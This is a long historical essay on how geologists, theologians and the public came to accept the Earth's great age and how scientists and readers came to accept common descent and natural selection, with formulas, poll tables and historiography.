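Kepler and Newton did much to establish that the Earth moves, and both believed that it was about 6,000 years old. That figure came from the Bible. Genesis gives the age of each patriarch when his son was born, and in the Hebrew text these ages add up to 1,656 years from Adam to Noah's Flood. Later books continue the chronology, though less neatly, to kings who also appear in Babylonian records. In 1650 James Ussher, the Archbishop of Armagh, used the whole sequence to date the Creation to 4004 BC. English printers began putting his dates in the margins of Bibles in 1701, and many readers came to treat them as part of Scripture.

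Ussher's date for the Creation was one of many. Burchfield (1975), in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*, gives 5529 BC for Theophilus of Antioch in the second century and 4000 BC for Martin Luther. Much of the difference comes from the texts they used, since the Greek translation that early Christians read makes many of the patriarchs a century older when their sons were born. The medieval Church could tolerate such disagreements because it claimed the authority to interpret Scripture. Protestant reformers gave more weight to the text itself, and the chronologies became stricter.

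### Reading time in the rocks

The comte de Buffon, who ran the royal botanical garden in Paris, tried to find the Earth's age by experiment. He heated iron balls of several sizes, timed how long they took to cool, and scaled the results up to a globe the size of the Earth. In 1778 he published an estimate of about 75,000 years and divided this history into seven epochs that readers could match to the days of Genesis. His manuscripts contain estimates of three million years and more. The theologians of Paris had made him retract some earlier claims in 1751, and he worried that readers could not picture a longer span, so the published figure is not reliable evidence of what he believed.

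James Hutton, a Scottish farmer and physician, based his argument about the Earth's age on its rocks. In a paper of 1785 he described a cycle in which rivers wear down the land, the debris settles on the seabed and hardens, and heat from below raises it into new land. Three years later, at Siccar Point on the Scottish coast, he found gently sloping red sandstone lying across the worn edges of older layers that stood almost upright. The older layers must have settled flat under water, hardened, tilted, risen and worn away before the sandstone settled on top of them. The whole pile must then have risen again. Hutton knew of nothing that could do this quickly. He wrote that he found "no vestige of a beginning, no prospect of an end". He meant that the rocks preserve no record of the Earth's origin, and did not deny that it had one.

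Some of his opponents feared for religion. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan thought that belief in a very old Earth had been "fatal" to the credit of Genesis and therefore to morality, a common fear in Britain after the French Revolution. His opponents also had evidence, since sea shells on mountains and boulders stranded far from their parent rock looked like the work of enormous floods. Louis Agassiz and others began to trace the boulders to vanished glaciers only around 1840.

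Fossils made a short history of the Earth much harder to defend. William Smith, who surveyed English canals, found that rock layers always came in the same order and that different layers held different fossils. He used this to make a geological map of England and Wales, published in 1815. Around Paris, Georges Cuvier and Alexandre Brongniart found beds of sea shells alternating with beds of freshwater shells. The sea must have come and gone several times, because a single flood would have jumbled the shells together. Cuvier and his colleague Jean-Baptiste Lamarck disagreed about whether species change, but both concluded from the fossils that the Earth's history was far longer than Genesis allows.

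### When geologists gave up the young Earth

By the 1820s, hardly any practising geologist in Britain or France still argued that the Earth was 6,000 years old. Specialists had taken about 40 years to accept a much older Earth, counting from the work of Buffon or Hutton. The leading British geology teachers, William Buckland at Oxford and Adam Sedgwick at Cambridge, were Anglican clergymen, and both taught that long ages had passed before humans appeared. According to the historian Francis Haber, whom Burchfield quotes, geologists of that decade kept the biblical dates for human history and described the Earth's total age only as "vast".

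Geologists gave up the Flood as an explanation a little later. Buckland argued in 1823 that it had left mud and bones in caves all over Europe. Sedgwick, then president of the Geological Society, publicly withdrew his support for such ideas in 1831, and Buckland did so in 1836.

Most of the geologists Charles Lyell was arguing with in *Principles of Geology*, which began to appear in 1830, already believed that the Earth was very old. Popular accounts often credit him with the idea of deep time. Scientific American's *When Lord Kelvin Nearly Killed Darwin's Theory*, for example, says the book cemented the idea. Lyell's opponents thought that violent upheavals had shaped the Earth, and he wanted to show that ordinary erosion, eruptions and earthquakes could have done so. He pointed out that Mount Etna consists of a great many lava flows and that those of historical times have added little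 to its bulk, so the volcano must be very old. Yet it stands on beds whose shells nearly all belong to living species, which makes it young by geological standards.

Writers outside geology resisted for longer. In 1844 William Cockburn, the Dean of York, attacked the geologists at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, and Sedgwick answered him at length. Cockburn had sympathisers in the press and among the clergy, but few among people who had studied the rocks.

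### Reading Genesis to fit

Believers could accept a very old Earth without giving up Genesis by adopting one of two compromises. In the day-age reading, each "day" of Creation stands for a long age. In the gap reading, the days are ordinary days, but an immense interval separates "in the beginning" from the first day. In this reading, most fossils belong to an earlier creation that God destroyed before starting again.

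Thomas Chalmers, a celebrated Scottish minister, taught the gap reading from 1804, and Buckland adopted it in his book of 1836. It suited geologists because they could put anything they found into the gap. The day-age reading was harder to defend because the order of the rocks had to match the order of the days. God makes plants on the third day and the Sun on the fourth, so if the days were ages, the plants had to survive thousands of years without sunlight. The day-age reading was still popular. Hugh Miller, a stonemason turned newspaper editor, defended it in *The Testimony of the Rocks* (1857), and the naturalists Arnold Guyot of Princeton and John William Dawson of Montreal taught it in North America.

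The historian Ronald Numbers recounts in *The Creationists* (1987) that Guyot and Dawson's version circulated widely in American colleges and seminaries in the late nineteenth century. The gap reading became even more popular among strict Protestants after the notes in the *Scofield Reference Bible*, the standard study Bible of the fundamentalist movement, endorsed it in 1909. That year, the Vatican's Biblical Commission allowed Catholics to take "day" to mean a period of time.

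Nobody polled ordinary churchgoers, so it is hard to say how many of them accepted an old Earth. The closest evidence is a 1929 survey of 700 American Protestant ministers on whether the Creation occurred "in the manner and time recorded in Genesis". Among Lutherans 89% said yes, compared with 63% of Baptists, 35% of Presbyterians and 11% of Episcopalians. But ministers could honestly say yes and still accept an old Earth, if they believed that a long gap preceded the six days or that the days were ages. The percentages are therefore upper limits on belief in a young Earth among these ministers, and the true shares may have been much lower.

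### Human antiquity, 1858 to 1863

Both readings did not change the date of Adam. Buckland, Cuvier and, at first, Lyell believed that people appeared only after the mammoth and other extinct animals had died out, and they could explain away evidence to the contrary. In 1797 John Frere, a Suffolk landowner, reported flint tools from about twelve feet down in a clay pit at Hoxne, but almost nobody paid attention. In the 1820s John MacEnery, a Catholic priest, found flints with the bones of extinct animals in Kents Cavern in Devon. Buckland told him that ancient Britons had probably dug through the cave floor and left the flints there. The objection was fair, because cave deposits are easily disturbed.

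In January 1858 quarrymen at Brixham broke into an unexplored cave. Hugh Falconer, an expert on fossil mammals, persuaded the Geological Society to set up a committee to supervise a dig, and the Royal Society helped to pay for it. William Pengelly, a local schoolmaster, removed the deposits one layer at a time and recorded where each object lay. By September he had found seven flint tools among the bones of extinct animals, beneath a sheet of stalagmite several inches thick. The sheet sealed the cave floor, so nobody could have put the tools there after it formed.

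Falconer then called on Jacques Boucher de Perthes, a customs official at Abbeville in northern France. Since the 1840s Boucher de Perthes had been publishing accounts of hand axes from the gravels of the river Somme, along with fanciful theories about prehistoric religion, and scientists had mostly ignored him. At Falconer's urging, the geologist Joseph Prestwich and the antiquarian John Evans went to see for themselves in April 1859. At Saint-Acheul, near Amiens, they had a hand axe photographed while it was still in undisturbed gravel. Prestwich reported to the Royal Society in May, and Lyell announced in September that he had changed his mind. By the time Lyell published *The Antiquity of Man* in 1863, few British geologists doubted that people had lived alongside the mammoth. That year, workmen near Abbeville planted a human jaw in the gravel. British experts who accepted the hand axes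 exposed the fraud and remained confident in the earlier finds.

The acceptance lag for human antiquity is 62 years counted from Frere's report, about 12 from Boucher de Perthes's first volume, and about one from the first tools at Brixham. The lag after Brixham was short largely because geologists had already accepted deep time. They had a detailed sequence of rocks and fossils, and only had to move one species further back in it. The group that had to agree was also small, and sceptics could travel to Amiens by boat and train to look at the gravel. They didn't have to accept a specific age in years, either. Prestwich suggested that the finds might bring the mammoth closer to the present instead of pushing humans further into the past.

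Theologians took longer to accept the antiquity of humankind, because earlier compromises had protected the human genealogies in Genesis. In 1890 William Henry Green of Princeton Theological Seminary argued that these genealogies skip generations and were never meant for calculating dates. Conservative Protestants who agreed with him could date Adam as early as the archaeologists required.

### Kelvin's cooling Earth

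By the 1850s many geologists wrote as if the Earth's past were unlimited. In a rare attempt at a figure, Charles Darwin estimated in 1859 that the sea had taken about 300 million years to wear away the rocks of the Weald, a district in southern England. Critics found the calculation so weak that he soon withdrew it.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was perhaps the most admired physicist in Britain, and he thought that unlimited time broke the laws of physics. An Earth that loses heat cannot have gone on in the same way for ever. Miners knew that rock gets hotter with depth, by about 1°F every 50 feet, so heat must be flowing out and the planet must once have been hotter. Kelvin supposed that the Earth began as molten rock at about 7,000°F, solidified, and then lost heat only by conduction through solid rock. The surface cools first, and the cold works its way inwards. The temperature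 therefore rises very steeply just below the surface at first, and more gently as time passes. The theory of conduction gives the steepness G after a time t as

G = V/√(πκt), so t = V²/(πκG²)

where V is the starting temperature and κ measures how fast a change in temperature spreads through rock. Kelvin took V as 7,000°F, G as 1/50°F per foot, and κ as 400 square feet per year, from measurements in Edinburgh. The formula then gives about 98 million years. V is squared, so a starting temperature of 10,000°F would have doubled the answer. In view of such uncertainties, his paper of 1863 allowed anything from 20 million to 400 million years.

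Kelvin's second argument was based on the Sun's heat. Gravity, which heats matter as it falls together, was the only adequate source he could think of. He therefore concluded in 1862 that the Sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years, and certainly for less than 500 million. His third argument, based on how tides slow the Earth's rotation, was much vaguer.

Kelvin grew more confident and narrowed his limits. Waseda University's *19th and 20th Century Earth Sciences* lists his and his colleagues' later estimates as 100 million, 50 million, 20 to 50 million, 20 to 40 million and finally 24 million years. His friend P. G. Tait went down to 10 million. This was awkward for Darwin, because natural selection seemed to need far more time. Geologists resisted the lowest figures but mostly accepted 100 million. Several calculated the age from the thickness of sediments or the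 salt in the sea and also got about 100 million.

That agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Each method depended on at least one rate that nobody could measure over the whole of the past, and Burchfield argues that scientists filled such gaps according to their preconceptions and respect for authority. In 1900 the geologist William Sollas raised Kelvin's figure, lowered the geologists' figures, and announced that all the estimates agreed on an age of 50 to 60 million years.

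In 1895 John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the worst mistake in Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. Kelvin had assumed that heat moves through the deep interior no better than through surface rock. If the interior is partly fluid or conducts heat better, heat from far below keeps replacing what the outer layers lose, so the steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface lasts much longer. Perry showed that this could raise the estimated age as much as a hundredfold, into the billions of years.

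Kelvin had also assumed that the Earth contained no source of new heat. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium constantly gives off heat, and in 1904 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said in a London lecture, with Kelvin in the audience, that this allowed a much longer history. Later calculations suggest that radioactive heat would have changed Kelvin's answer only slightly if he had kept his rigid, conducting globe. Perry's objection was therefore the more serious one, though textbooks often say that radioactive heat refuted Kelvin.

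### Radioactive clocks

Radioactivity was more useful as a clock. A fixed fraction of the atoms of a radioactive element decays each year, whatever the temperature or pressure. If a mineral started with uranium and no lead, and has since lost neither, its age is

t = (1/λ) ln(1 + D/P)

where P is the number of uranium atoms left, D is the number of lead atoms they have produced, and λ is the fraction that decays each year. Half of any quantity of uranium-238, the commonest form, decays in 4.47 billion years, so λ is about 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰. A mineral with one such lead atom for every 17 of uranium-238 is therefore about 370 million years old. That is the age that Arthur Holmes, a young English geologist, found for a Norwegian rock when he tried an early version of the method. By 1911 the oldest date had reached 1.64 billion years.

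Many geologists were unimpressed by the new dates. They had already shortened their account of the Earth's history to 100 million years to satisfy one physicist, and others were now proposing more than ten times as long. Most kept to their own methods through the 1910s and 1920s. To accept the new dates, they had to recognise that their own estimates were too low because today's rates of erosion are unusually high. They did so during the 1930s and 1940s. By then, Holmes's estimates of the Earth's age exceeded astronomers' estimates of the age of the universe.

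No rock on the surface survives from the Earth's formation, so dating rocks gives only a minimum age. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, turned to meteorites, which probably formed at the same time as the planets. He made use of the fact that uranium-235 decays to lead-207 much faster than uranium-238 decays to lead-206. A third form, lead-204, does not come from uranium and serves as a baseline. If several meteorites formed together with different amounts of uranium, a graph of lead-207 against lead-206, each divided by lead-204, is a straight line, and its slope depends only on the age:

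slope = (1/138) × (e^(λ₂₃₅t) - 1)/(e^(λ₂₃₈t) - 1)

The present ratio of uranium-238 to uranium-235 is 138. Patterson measured three stony meteorites and two iron ones. The iron ones contained almost no uranium, so they preserved the original lead. The lead isotope ratios of all five fell on a line, and in 1956 he published an age of 4.55 billion years, give or take 70 million. Lead from ocean sediment fell on the same line, which linked the Earth's age to that of the meteorites. The estimate has barely changed since.

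| Year | Who | Estimated age | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Ussher | about 5,650 years | Bible and ancient histories |
| 1778 | Buffon | 75,000 years | cooling iron balls |
| 1863 | Kelvin | 98 million years | heat conduction |
| 1897 | Kelvin | 20–40 million years | revised conduction argument |
| 1911 | Holmes | at least 1.64 billion years | uranium and lead in minerals |
| 1947 | Holmes | 3.35 billion years | forms of lead in ores |
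| 1956 | Patterson | 4.55 billion years | forms of lead in meteorites |

After specialists agreed that the Earth was very old, they took about 130 years to work out its age. Leading scientists of the late nineteenth century were wrong about the age by a factor of a hundred or more, and Kelvin's estimates moved further from the truth as he revised them. Yet none of the main participants proposed going back to 6,000 years, because the evidence against that figure did not depend on knowing the true age.

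### The return of the young Earth

Around 1900, young-earth creationism was marginal even among conservative Protestants. *The Fundamentals*, the booklets of 1910 to 1915 that gave fundamentalism its name, included an essay on evolution by George Frederick Wright, an amateur geologist who accepted an old Earth. William Jennings Bryan, the politician who led the campaign against evolution in the 1920s, thought the days of Genesis were long ages and admitted at the Scopes trial in 1925 that the world was far more than 6,000 years old.

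The main exception was the Seventh-day Adventist Church, whose prophet Ellen White taught that Noah's Flood had buried the fossils. George McCready Price, a self-taught Adventist geologist, built on this teaching in *The New Geology* (1923). He argued that any fossil-bearing layer can lie on top of any other, so the order of the fossils, and the long history that geologists inferred from it, was an illusion. He relied on places where older rocks lie on top of younger ones. Geologists explain these as slabs that moved along faults, and they can often find rock crushed by the movement. Fundamentalists admired Price, but most didn't adopt his chronology. In 1935 he helped found a society for creationists of all kinds, but it fell apart when his allies found that the others would not accept a young Earth.

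Conservative Protestants with scientific training, however, were coming to accept an old Earth. J. Laurence Kulp, a geochemist at Columbia University and a member of the strict Plymouth Brethren, had done so while studying geology. In 1950 he published a detailed attack on Price's theory for fellow evangelicals. An observer at the time could reasonably have predicted that belief in a young Earth would die out within a generation or two.

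In 1961 Henry Morris, a hydraulic engineer, and John Whitcomb, a theologian, published *The Genesis Flood*. They revived Price's argument without his Adventist theology and claimed that a single year of flooding had laid down most of the world's fossil-bearing rock. One critic thought the book succeeded mainly because it looked like a legitimate work of science, with features such as footnotes. Morris and Whitcomb said the real issue was what God had revealed, not how to interpret the geological details. Two years later Morris and others founded the Creation Research Society. Its original steering committee of eighteen included six biologists and one geologist. Within a decade the society had 450 members with graduate degrees in science and 1,600 without. By 1980 Morris's books were available in ten foreign languages.

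The reversal took place among believers and in some of their institutions, not among geologists. Belief in a young Earth went from an Adventist peculiarity to what Numbers calls "apparent orthodoxy". He could not tell how many of the movement's supporters had changed their views and how many had always believed something similar without saying so. The 1929 survey is consistent with many having believed it all along. The clergy and writers who promoted the compromises probably persuaded fewer churchgoers than their books suggest.

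### Polls on the Earth's age

Survey results on the age of the Earth vary greatly with the wording. *Americans' Scientific Knowledge and Beliefs about Human Evolution in the Year of Darwin* (Bishop, Thomas and colleagues, 2010) reported answers to two statements about a young Earth, one of which mentioned God. The table compares them with answers from a 2021 survey of 1,134 adults, reported in the Carsey School of Public Policy's *Conspiracy vs. Science*. It also includes the approximate long-run results of a National Science Board question discussed in the National Center for Science Education's *Just How Many Young-Earth Creationists Are There in the U.S.?*

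| Statement put to American adults | Old-Earth answer | Young-Earth or dissenting answer | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is billions of years old (2021) | 75% | about 8% | 17% |
| The Earth is less than 10,000 years old (published 2010) | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| God created the universe, the Earth, living things and the first two people within the past 10,000 years (published 2010) | 50% | 39% | 11% |
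| The continents have been moving for millions of years | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Mentioning God and the first people in a survey question more than doubles the share of respondents who choose a young Earth. This effect probably also inflates the usual estimate of young-earth belief, which comes from Gallup's question about human origins. In 2024, 37% of Americans told Gallup that God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years. Research Co.'s *Canadians and Americans at Odds on Origin of Humans on Earth* (2026) put the figure at 39%, compared with 20% in Canada. Neither question covers the age of the planet. Bishop and colleagues found that 56% of the people who chose Gallup's creationist answer also agreed that dinosaurs died out about 65 million years ago.

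The National Center for Science Education concludes from the continents question that committed young-earth creationists are at most a tenth of Americans. Between a tenth and a fifth seems a safer estimate, because many people agree with whatever statement they hear. Bishop and colleagues found that 60% agreed that a recent worldwide flood made most of the rock layers, while 78% agreed that the layers date back hundreds of millions of years.

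Many others don't know how old the Earth is. When Bishop and colleagues offered a choice of ages, only 43% picked billions of years. Physics Today's *US public split on acceptance of some scientific knowledge* (2014) reported an Associated Press poll in which 36% did not accept that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, though some of them may have doubted only the figure.

Slightly fewer people accept that the Earth is billions of years old than that it goes around the Sun, which 83% agreed with in the Carsey survey. Opinion on the Earth's age is also more politically divided. Among people who approved of Donald Trump's record as president, 68% said that the Earth is billions of years old, compared with 81% of those who disapproved, while the two groups barely differed on whether it goes around the Sun. Education made no significant difference to answers about the Earth's age. Neither did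 generation, so the replacement of older generations by younger ones is unlikely to raise acceptance much in the near future.

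## Evolution among scientists

When Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in November 1859, geologists already accepted that the Earth was old enough for his theory. He argued for common descent and proposed natural selection as the main cause of evolution. Individuals vary, and some variations help them survive and breed. Offspring tend to inherit these variations, so they become more common. Most British naturalists accepted common descent within about ten years, but biologists continued to doubt that natural selection was the main cause until the 1930s and 1940s.

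Victorian writers used the word "Darwinism" for either common descent or natural selection, which makes it hard to tell from their statements when each idea was accepted. In 1868 Thomas Henry Huxley, a zoologist and leading defender of Darwin, congratulated him on seeing his ideas triumph in his own lifetime. Larson (2009), in *The Reception of Darwinism in the Nineteenth Century*, thinks Huxley probably meant only common descent, because Huxley had doubts about natural selection. Darwin himself distinguished between the two ideas. In 1863 he told the Harvard botanist Asa Gray that he cared a great deal about natural selection, but that it seemed "utterly unimportant" compared with the question of whether species had changed at all.

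### How quickly British scientists changed their minds

Darwin had few supporters at first. Huxley recalled in *On the Reception of the Origin of Species* (1887) that a general council of scientists in 1860 would have condemned them by an overwhelming majority. Huxley enjoyed telling this story, which made the later victory look larger, but other accounts of 1860 also describe a cool reception.

*Planck's Principle* (1978), by the philosopher David Hull with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, is the best-known attempt to measure how scientists came to accept evolution after 1859. It covers 67 British scientists whose views on evolution could be established from their writings. It compares each man's age in 1859 with the date he accepted that species evolve, whether or not he also accepted natural selection. By 1869 about three quarters of them had accepted evolution.

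Age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance. Among the scientists who had accepted evolution by 1869, the younger ones did so no sooner than the older ones. Those who still held out after 1869 were, on average, almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. So Planck's principle gets some support from the last quarter of the group and very little from the rest. Because the study followed individuals, the change it found among the majority came from scientists changing their minds.

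The sample leaves out anyone who kept quiet. It favours scientists eminent enough for someone to have preserved their letters, and we can learn little from it about museum assistants, provincial collectors or people who took up science after 1869. Change was also uneven between fields. According to The Victorian Web's review of a recent book on Darwin's reception, critics were still complaining in the twentieth century that botanists in the Linnean Society held pre-Darwinian views of species.

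Conversions are also hard to date. Alfred Newton, a Cambridge zoologist, later claimed that the *Origin* had persuaded him at once. The historian Martin Hewitt (2025), writing about his book *Darwinism's Generations*, reports that the few letters surviving from those years suggest otherwise, and that clergymen's vulgar attacks on Darwin moved Newton before Darwin's arguments did. Newton kept tens of thousands of letters from the rest of his life, so Hewitt suspects that he removed some of the early ones. Charles Lyell, a close friend of Darwin, went through nearly a decade of painful doubt before he endorsed much of the theory in 1868. Dating errors of a few years would distort the curve between 1859 and 1869, but they would have less effect on the share who had accepted evolution by 1869.

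Hewitt studied more than 2,000 Victorians, including many who were not scientists, and found a much stronger generational pattern than Hull and his colleagues. People born between about 1797 and 1813 were mostly hostile to the *Origin*, while those born between about 1830 and 1845 often accepted it easily. Endersby (2025), in *Picturing evolution*, objects that this result depends on a strict definition of a Darwinian. Hewitt does not count Benjamin Jowett, the master of an Oxford college, as a convert, although Jowett accepted that all species had natural origins and named Darwin as one of three men who had formed his mind. If Endersby is right, the two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Hewitt's stricter test comes closer to measuring acceptance of Darwin's whole theory. Age may have mattered more for accepting the whole theory than for accepting common descent.

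### North America, Germany and France

Virtually no American naturalist had publicly endorsed evolution before 1859. Numbers found that about twenty years later, defenders of special creation could name only two working naturalists in North America who still agreed with them, John William Dawson and Arnold Guyot, who had fitted the days of Genesis to geological ages. In a separate study of naturalists in the National Academy of Sciences, which Larson quotes, Numbers concluded that by the mid-1870s nearly all had converted to evolution or died. This finding doesn't show how much of the change came from conversion. Louis Agassiz of Harvard, the most famous American opponent, died unconvinced in 1873.

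In Germany, the leading country for laboratory biology, the zoologist Ernst Haeckel began campaigning for evolution in the 1860s. Many German anatomists had explained the similarities between animals as variations on an ideal, unchanging plan, but Haeckel and his students attributed these similarities to common ancestry and drew up family trees. He combined natural selection with the inheritance of characteristics acquired during life, an idea usually associated with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

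France was slower, partly because French zoologists thought they had already settled whether species evolved. Georges Cuvier had ridiculed Lamarck's theory of evolution early in the nineteenth century, and his authority kept the subject out of favour for a generation after 1859. The Academy of Sciences in Paris did not elect Darwin a corresponding member until 1878, and it placed him in the botany section. French biologists who accepted evolution usually preferred Lamarck's account of how it worked.

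Elsewhere, the idea spread along with British science and its institutions. Scientists in Canada, Australia and New Zealand took it up early, whereas Larson finds that it had little effect on nineteenth-century science in southern Europe or Latin America. A lag of ten years therefore describes only British scientists and would be far off for their French colleagues, who could read the same evidence.

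### Why common descent was easy to accept

Evolution was a familiar idea before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Lamarck had published his theory in 1809, and in 1844 an anonymous bestseller, *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, had made evolution a topic of drawing-room conversation. Lyell devoted three chapters of *Principles of Geology* to arguing against it. In *The Argument for Organic Evolution Before The Origin of Species*, Lovejoy (1909) quotes an observation from before 1859 that people who believed that species changed generally dropped Lamarck's explanation and did not attempt another. Some naturalists were therefore used to considering the fact of evolution separately from its cause before Darwin gave them a better explanation.

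Common descent also explained what naturalists saw in their daily work. A human hand, a whale's paddle and a bat's wing share an arrangement of bones, although an engineer would be unlikely to choose the same arrangement for grasping, swimming and flying. Humans have the remains of a tail. Shared ancestry gave naturalists a reason to expect such features, though a creator could also have made animals this way.

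Geography was just as useful. In 1858 the ornithologist Philip Sclater divided the world into six regions, each with its own kinds of birds, on the assumption that God had created species in the places that suited them. After 1859 he reinterpreted the regions as places where groups had evolved and spread until seas, deserts or mountains stopped them. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, pointed out that the islands of Bali and Lombok are less than fifteen miles apart but differ more in their birds and mammals than England and Japan do. If species had been created to suit their surroundings, two neighbouring tropical islands should have had much the same ones. Wallace wrote that under special creation, an animal's location was a fact with no further explanation. Evolution made it a problem biologists could research, which appealed to ambitious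 young ones.

The most famous fossils came a little late to explain the first wave of conversions. Quarrymen in Bavaria found the feathered *Archaeopteryx* in 1861, and Huxley presented it in 1868 as a link between reptiles and birds. The American palaeontologist Othniel Marsh described birds with teeth in 1872, and during that decade he assembled a series of fossil horses that ran from small animals with several toes to the modern horse with one. Huxley called the horses "demonstrative evidence of evolution" in 1876, when most of his British colleagues already accepted evolution. Marsh's discoveries made the theory very difficult to abandon, but those colleagues had probably been persuaded more by the older and more general evidence that extinct species usually resemble those in the fossil layers just above and below.

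Darwin's supporters were also well organised. Huxley and eight friends dined together from 1864 as the X Club, and they helped allies into university posts, museums, journals and the offices of scientific societies. By the 1880s the remaining opponents complained that evolution had become a dogma. This calls for some caution about the later figures, because a young zoologist who wanted a job had an incentive to profess evolution. But that incentive can't explain why so many established scientists had already accepted it.

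Religious scientists could accept common descent without giving up a creator. Gray, an orthodox Christian who arranged the American publication of the *Origin*, suggested that God guided evolution by supplying the useful variations. This left little role for natural selection, since a species that received only good variations would hardly need bad ones weeded out. The Duke of Argyll and the zoologist St George Mivart thought instead that God had built a direction into the laws of nature at the beginning. Others made an exception for the human mind. Wallace argued in 1869 that natural selection could have given early humans a brain only slightly better than an ape's, so a higher intelligence must have intervened. Lyell agreed, to Darwin's dismay.

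### Why natural selection took so much longer

Darwin had no workable theory of inheritance. Like most of his contemporaries, he thought that offspring usually blend the characteristics of their parents. If one animal in a large population is born with a useful new trait, its mate will almost certainly lack it, so its young will have half of the trait, its grandchildren a quarter, and its descendants after ten generations less than a thousandth. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin pressed this objection in 1867. Wallace answered that variation is spread over a whole population, so the average shifts if the survivors come mainly from one end of the range. This was correct but incomplete, because blending would still remove the variation that selection needs.

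In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles which collect in the eggs and sperm. The particles could lie dormant and reappear later, so a useful trait might escape dilution. They could also carry changes acquired during life, which would speed up evolution, and Darwin wanted this because Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age seemed to leave too little time for natural selection alone. Few biologists believed in the particles. In Germany, August Weismann argued that nothing acquired during life can reach the next generation. He cut the tails off several generations of mice to show that their young still grew normal ones. Lamarck's followers replied that an amputation was not the kind of change they meant.

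By 1900 biologists had several alternatives to natural selection. Lamarckians thought that animals passed on the effects of use and effort, which would let a whole population change in the same direction at once. Supporters of orthogenesis, or directed evolution, held that a trend could continue by its own momentum even when it did harm, and cited the enormous antlers of the extinct Irish elk. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries grew evening primroses that seemed to produce new species in a single generation, which suggested that evolution might happen in jumps. Jumps would not need much time and would fit the gaps in the fossil record. Scientists had respectable reasons to consider each of these ideas, as astronomers had when they doubted Copernicus.

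In 1903 the German botanist Eberhard Dennert declared that Darwinism was on its deathbed. The Stanford entomologist Vernon Kellogg, surveying the field in 1907, agreed that natural selection was in trouble but thought its rivals were no better off, because useful mutations were too rare and nobody had found a mechanism for directed evolution or for Lamarck's theory. He added that biologists considered the descent of species as well proved as gravitation. Creationists picked up the doubts about natural selection but missed the agreement about descent. Numbers describes how books with titles such as *The Collapse of Evolution* convinced them that scientists were abandoning evolution altogether, and that the clergy who had accepted it had given in too early.

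Scientists could accept evolution while rejecting natural selection, the most unsettling explanation for it. Common descent made people relatives of the apes, but a believer in progress could see evolution as an ascent with humanity at the top. Natural selection, however, has no goal. It works on variations that arise regardless of what the animal needs, and it removes most of them through death or failure to breed. The astronomer John Herschel, for example, insisted that an intelligence must be steering the changes. Bowler (2009), in *Evolution, Society, and Culture, 1875-1925*, argues that evolution became popular because people saw it as a scientific version of progress, and that scientists questioned natural selection more fiercely in the late nineteenth century than they had in the 1860s. Many of those whom Hull and his colleagues would count as having accepted evolution had therefore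 accepted a much more comfortable theory than the one in the *Origin*.

It is hard to say how much of the delay this discomfort caused. Herschel disliked an unguided process, but a biologist with no religious objection still had to worry about blending inheritance and Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. After 1900, biologists' doubts faded within a few decades once those problems had answers, which suggests that the scientific problems mattered a great deal.

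### What genetics and mathematics changed

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, had published the essential part of the answer in 1866, but biologists took little notice until 1900. Breeding peas, he found that parents pass on separate factors, now called genes, which can be hidden in one generation and return intact in the next. In 1908 the mathematician G. H. Hardy and the physician Wilhelm Weinberg independently worked out what this means for a population. Let a gene have two forms, A and a, with frequencies p and q, where p + q = 1. If mating is random and nothing favours either form, the next generation has the types AA, Aa and aa in the proportions p², 2pq and q². The frequency of A among them is

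p² + pq = p(p + q) = p

so it stays the same. Under blending, by contrast, each child is the average of two parents, and the variance of a trait halves in every generation. Mendel's system keeps variation in stock for selection to work on.

Genetics at first made natural selection less popular. Many early geneticists studied large, obvious differences and concluded, like de Vries, that new species arise by jumps. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who began breeding fruit flies in New York around 1908, was among the sceptics. Hull, in *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science*, notes that Morgan's results with the flies eventually forced him to abandon nearly every basic belief he had designed his experiments to support. He gave them up one at a time. Most of the mutations in his laboratory had modest effects, and they followed Mendel's rules. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that many such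 genes, each with a small effect, would together produce the smooth variation in traits like height that Darwin had relied on.

Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright then calculated how fast selection could work. In the simplest case, a form of a gene that gives its carriers an advantage s changes in frequency each generation by

Δp = sp(1 - p)/(1 + sp)

For small s, this is almost exactly the logistic curve that describes the spread of a belief. With an advantage of only 1%, a gene goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations, or about 920 years for an animal that breeds once a year. Even Kelvin's lowest estimates of the Earth's age would have allowed time for thousands of such changes one after another, and by then radioactive dating had shown that the Earth was far older.

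Few of Darwin's early supporters saw his theory as one about populations and probabilities. According to The New York Review of Books' *Charles Darwin*, the American philosopher C. S. Peirce recognised this at once, but most Darwinians took about fifty years. Field biologists took longer, since few of them could follow the mathematics. *Introducing "The Trial of the Century"* recounts that biologists in the 1920s agreed that evolution had occurred but still argued over how. Theodosius Dobzhansky's *Genetics and the Origin of Species* (1937) put the mathematical theory into terms that naturalists could use, and over the next decade Ernst Mayr applied it to the formation of species and George Gaylord Simpson to fossils. By the late 1940s most English-speaking biologists accepted natural selection as the main cause of adaptation.

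Biologists came to accept natural selection in about the 1940s. Nobody surveyed them at the time, so this date is based on their books and conferences and could be wrong by several years. Acceptance came 80 to 90 years after the *Origin* and 10 to 20 years after Fisher published *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* in 1930. The second interval is not much longer than British scientists had taken to accept common descent.

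## Evolution among the public

Nobody polled the public about evolution in Darwin's lifetime, so the best evidence of ordinary readers' views is what the press printed for them. Alvar Ellegård, in *Darwin and the General Reader* (1958), studied more than a hundred British newspapers and magazines published between 1859 and 1872. He measured how much space each gave to Darwin and scored its attitude to questions such as natural selection and the natural origin of humans. Literary and scientific magazines discussed the *Origin* at once, but the popular press largely ignored it until people saw what it implied about God and human nature. Papers then tended to take positions that matched their readers' religion and politics. Ellegård concluded that the public generally accepted evolution during these years but, like many scientists, ignored or rejected natural selection.

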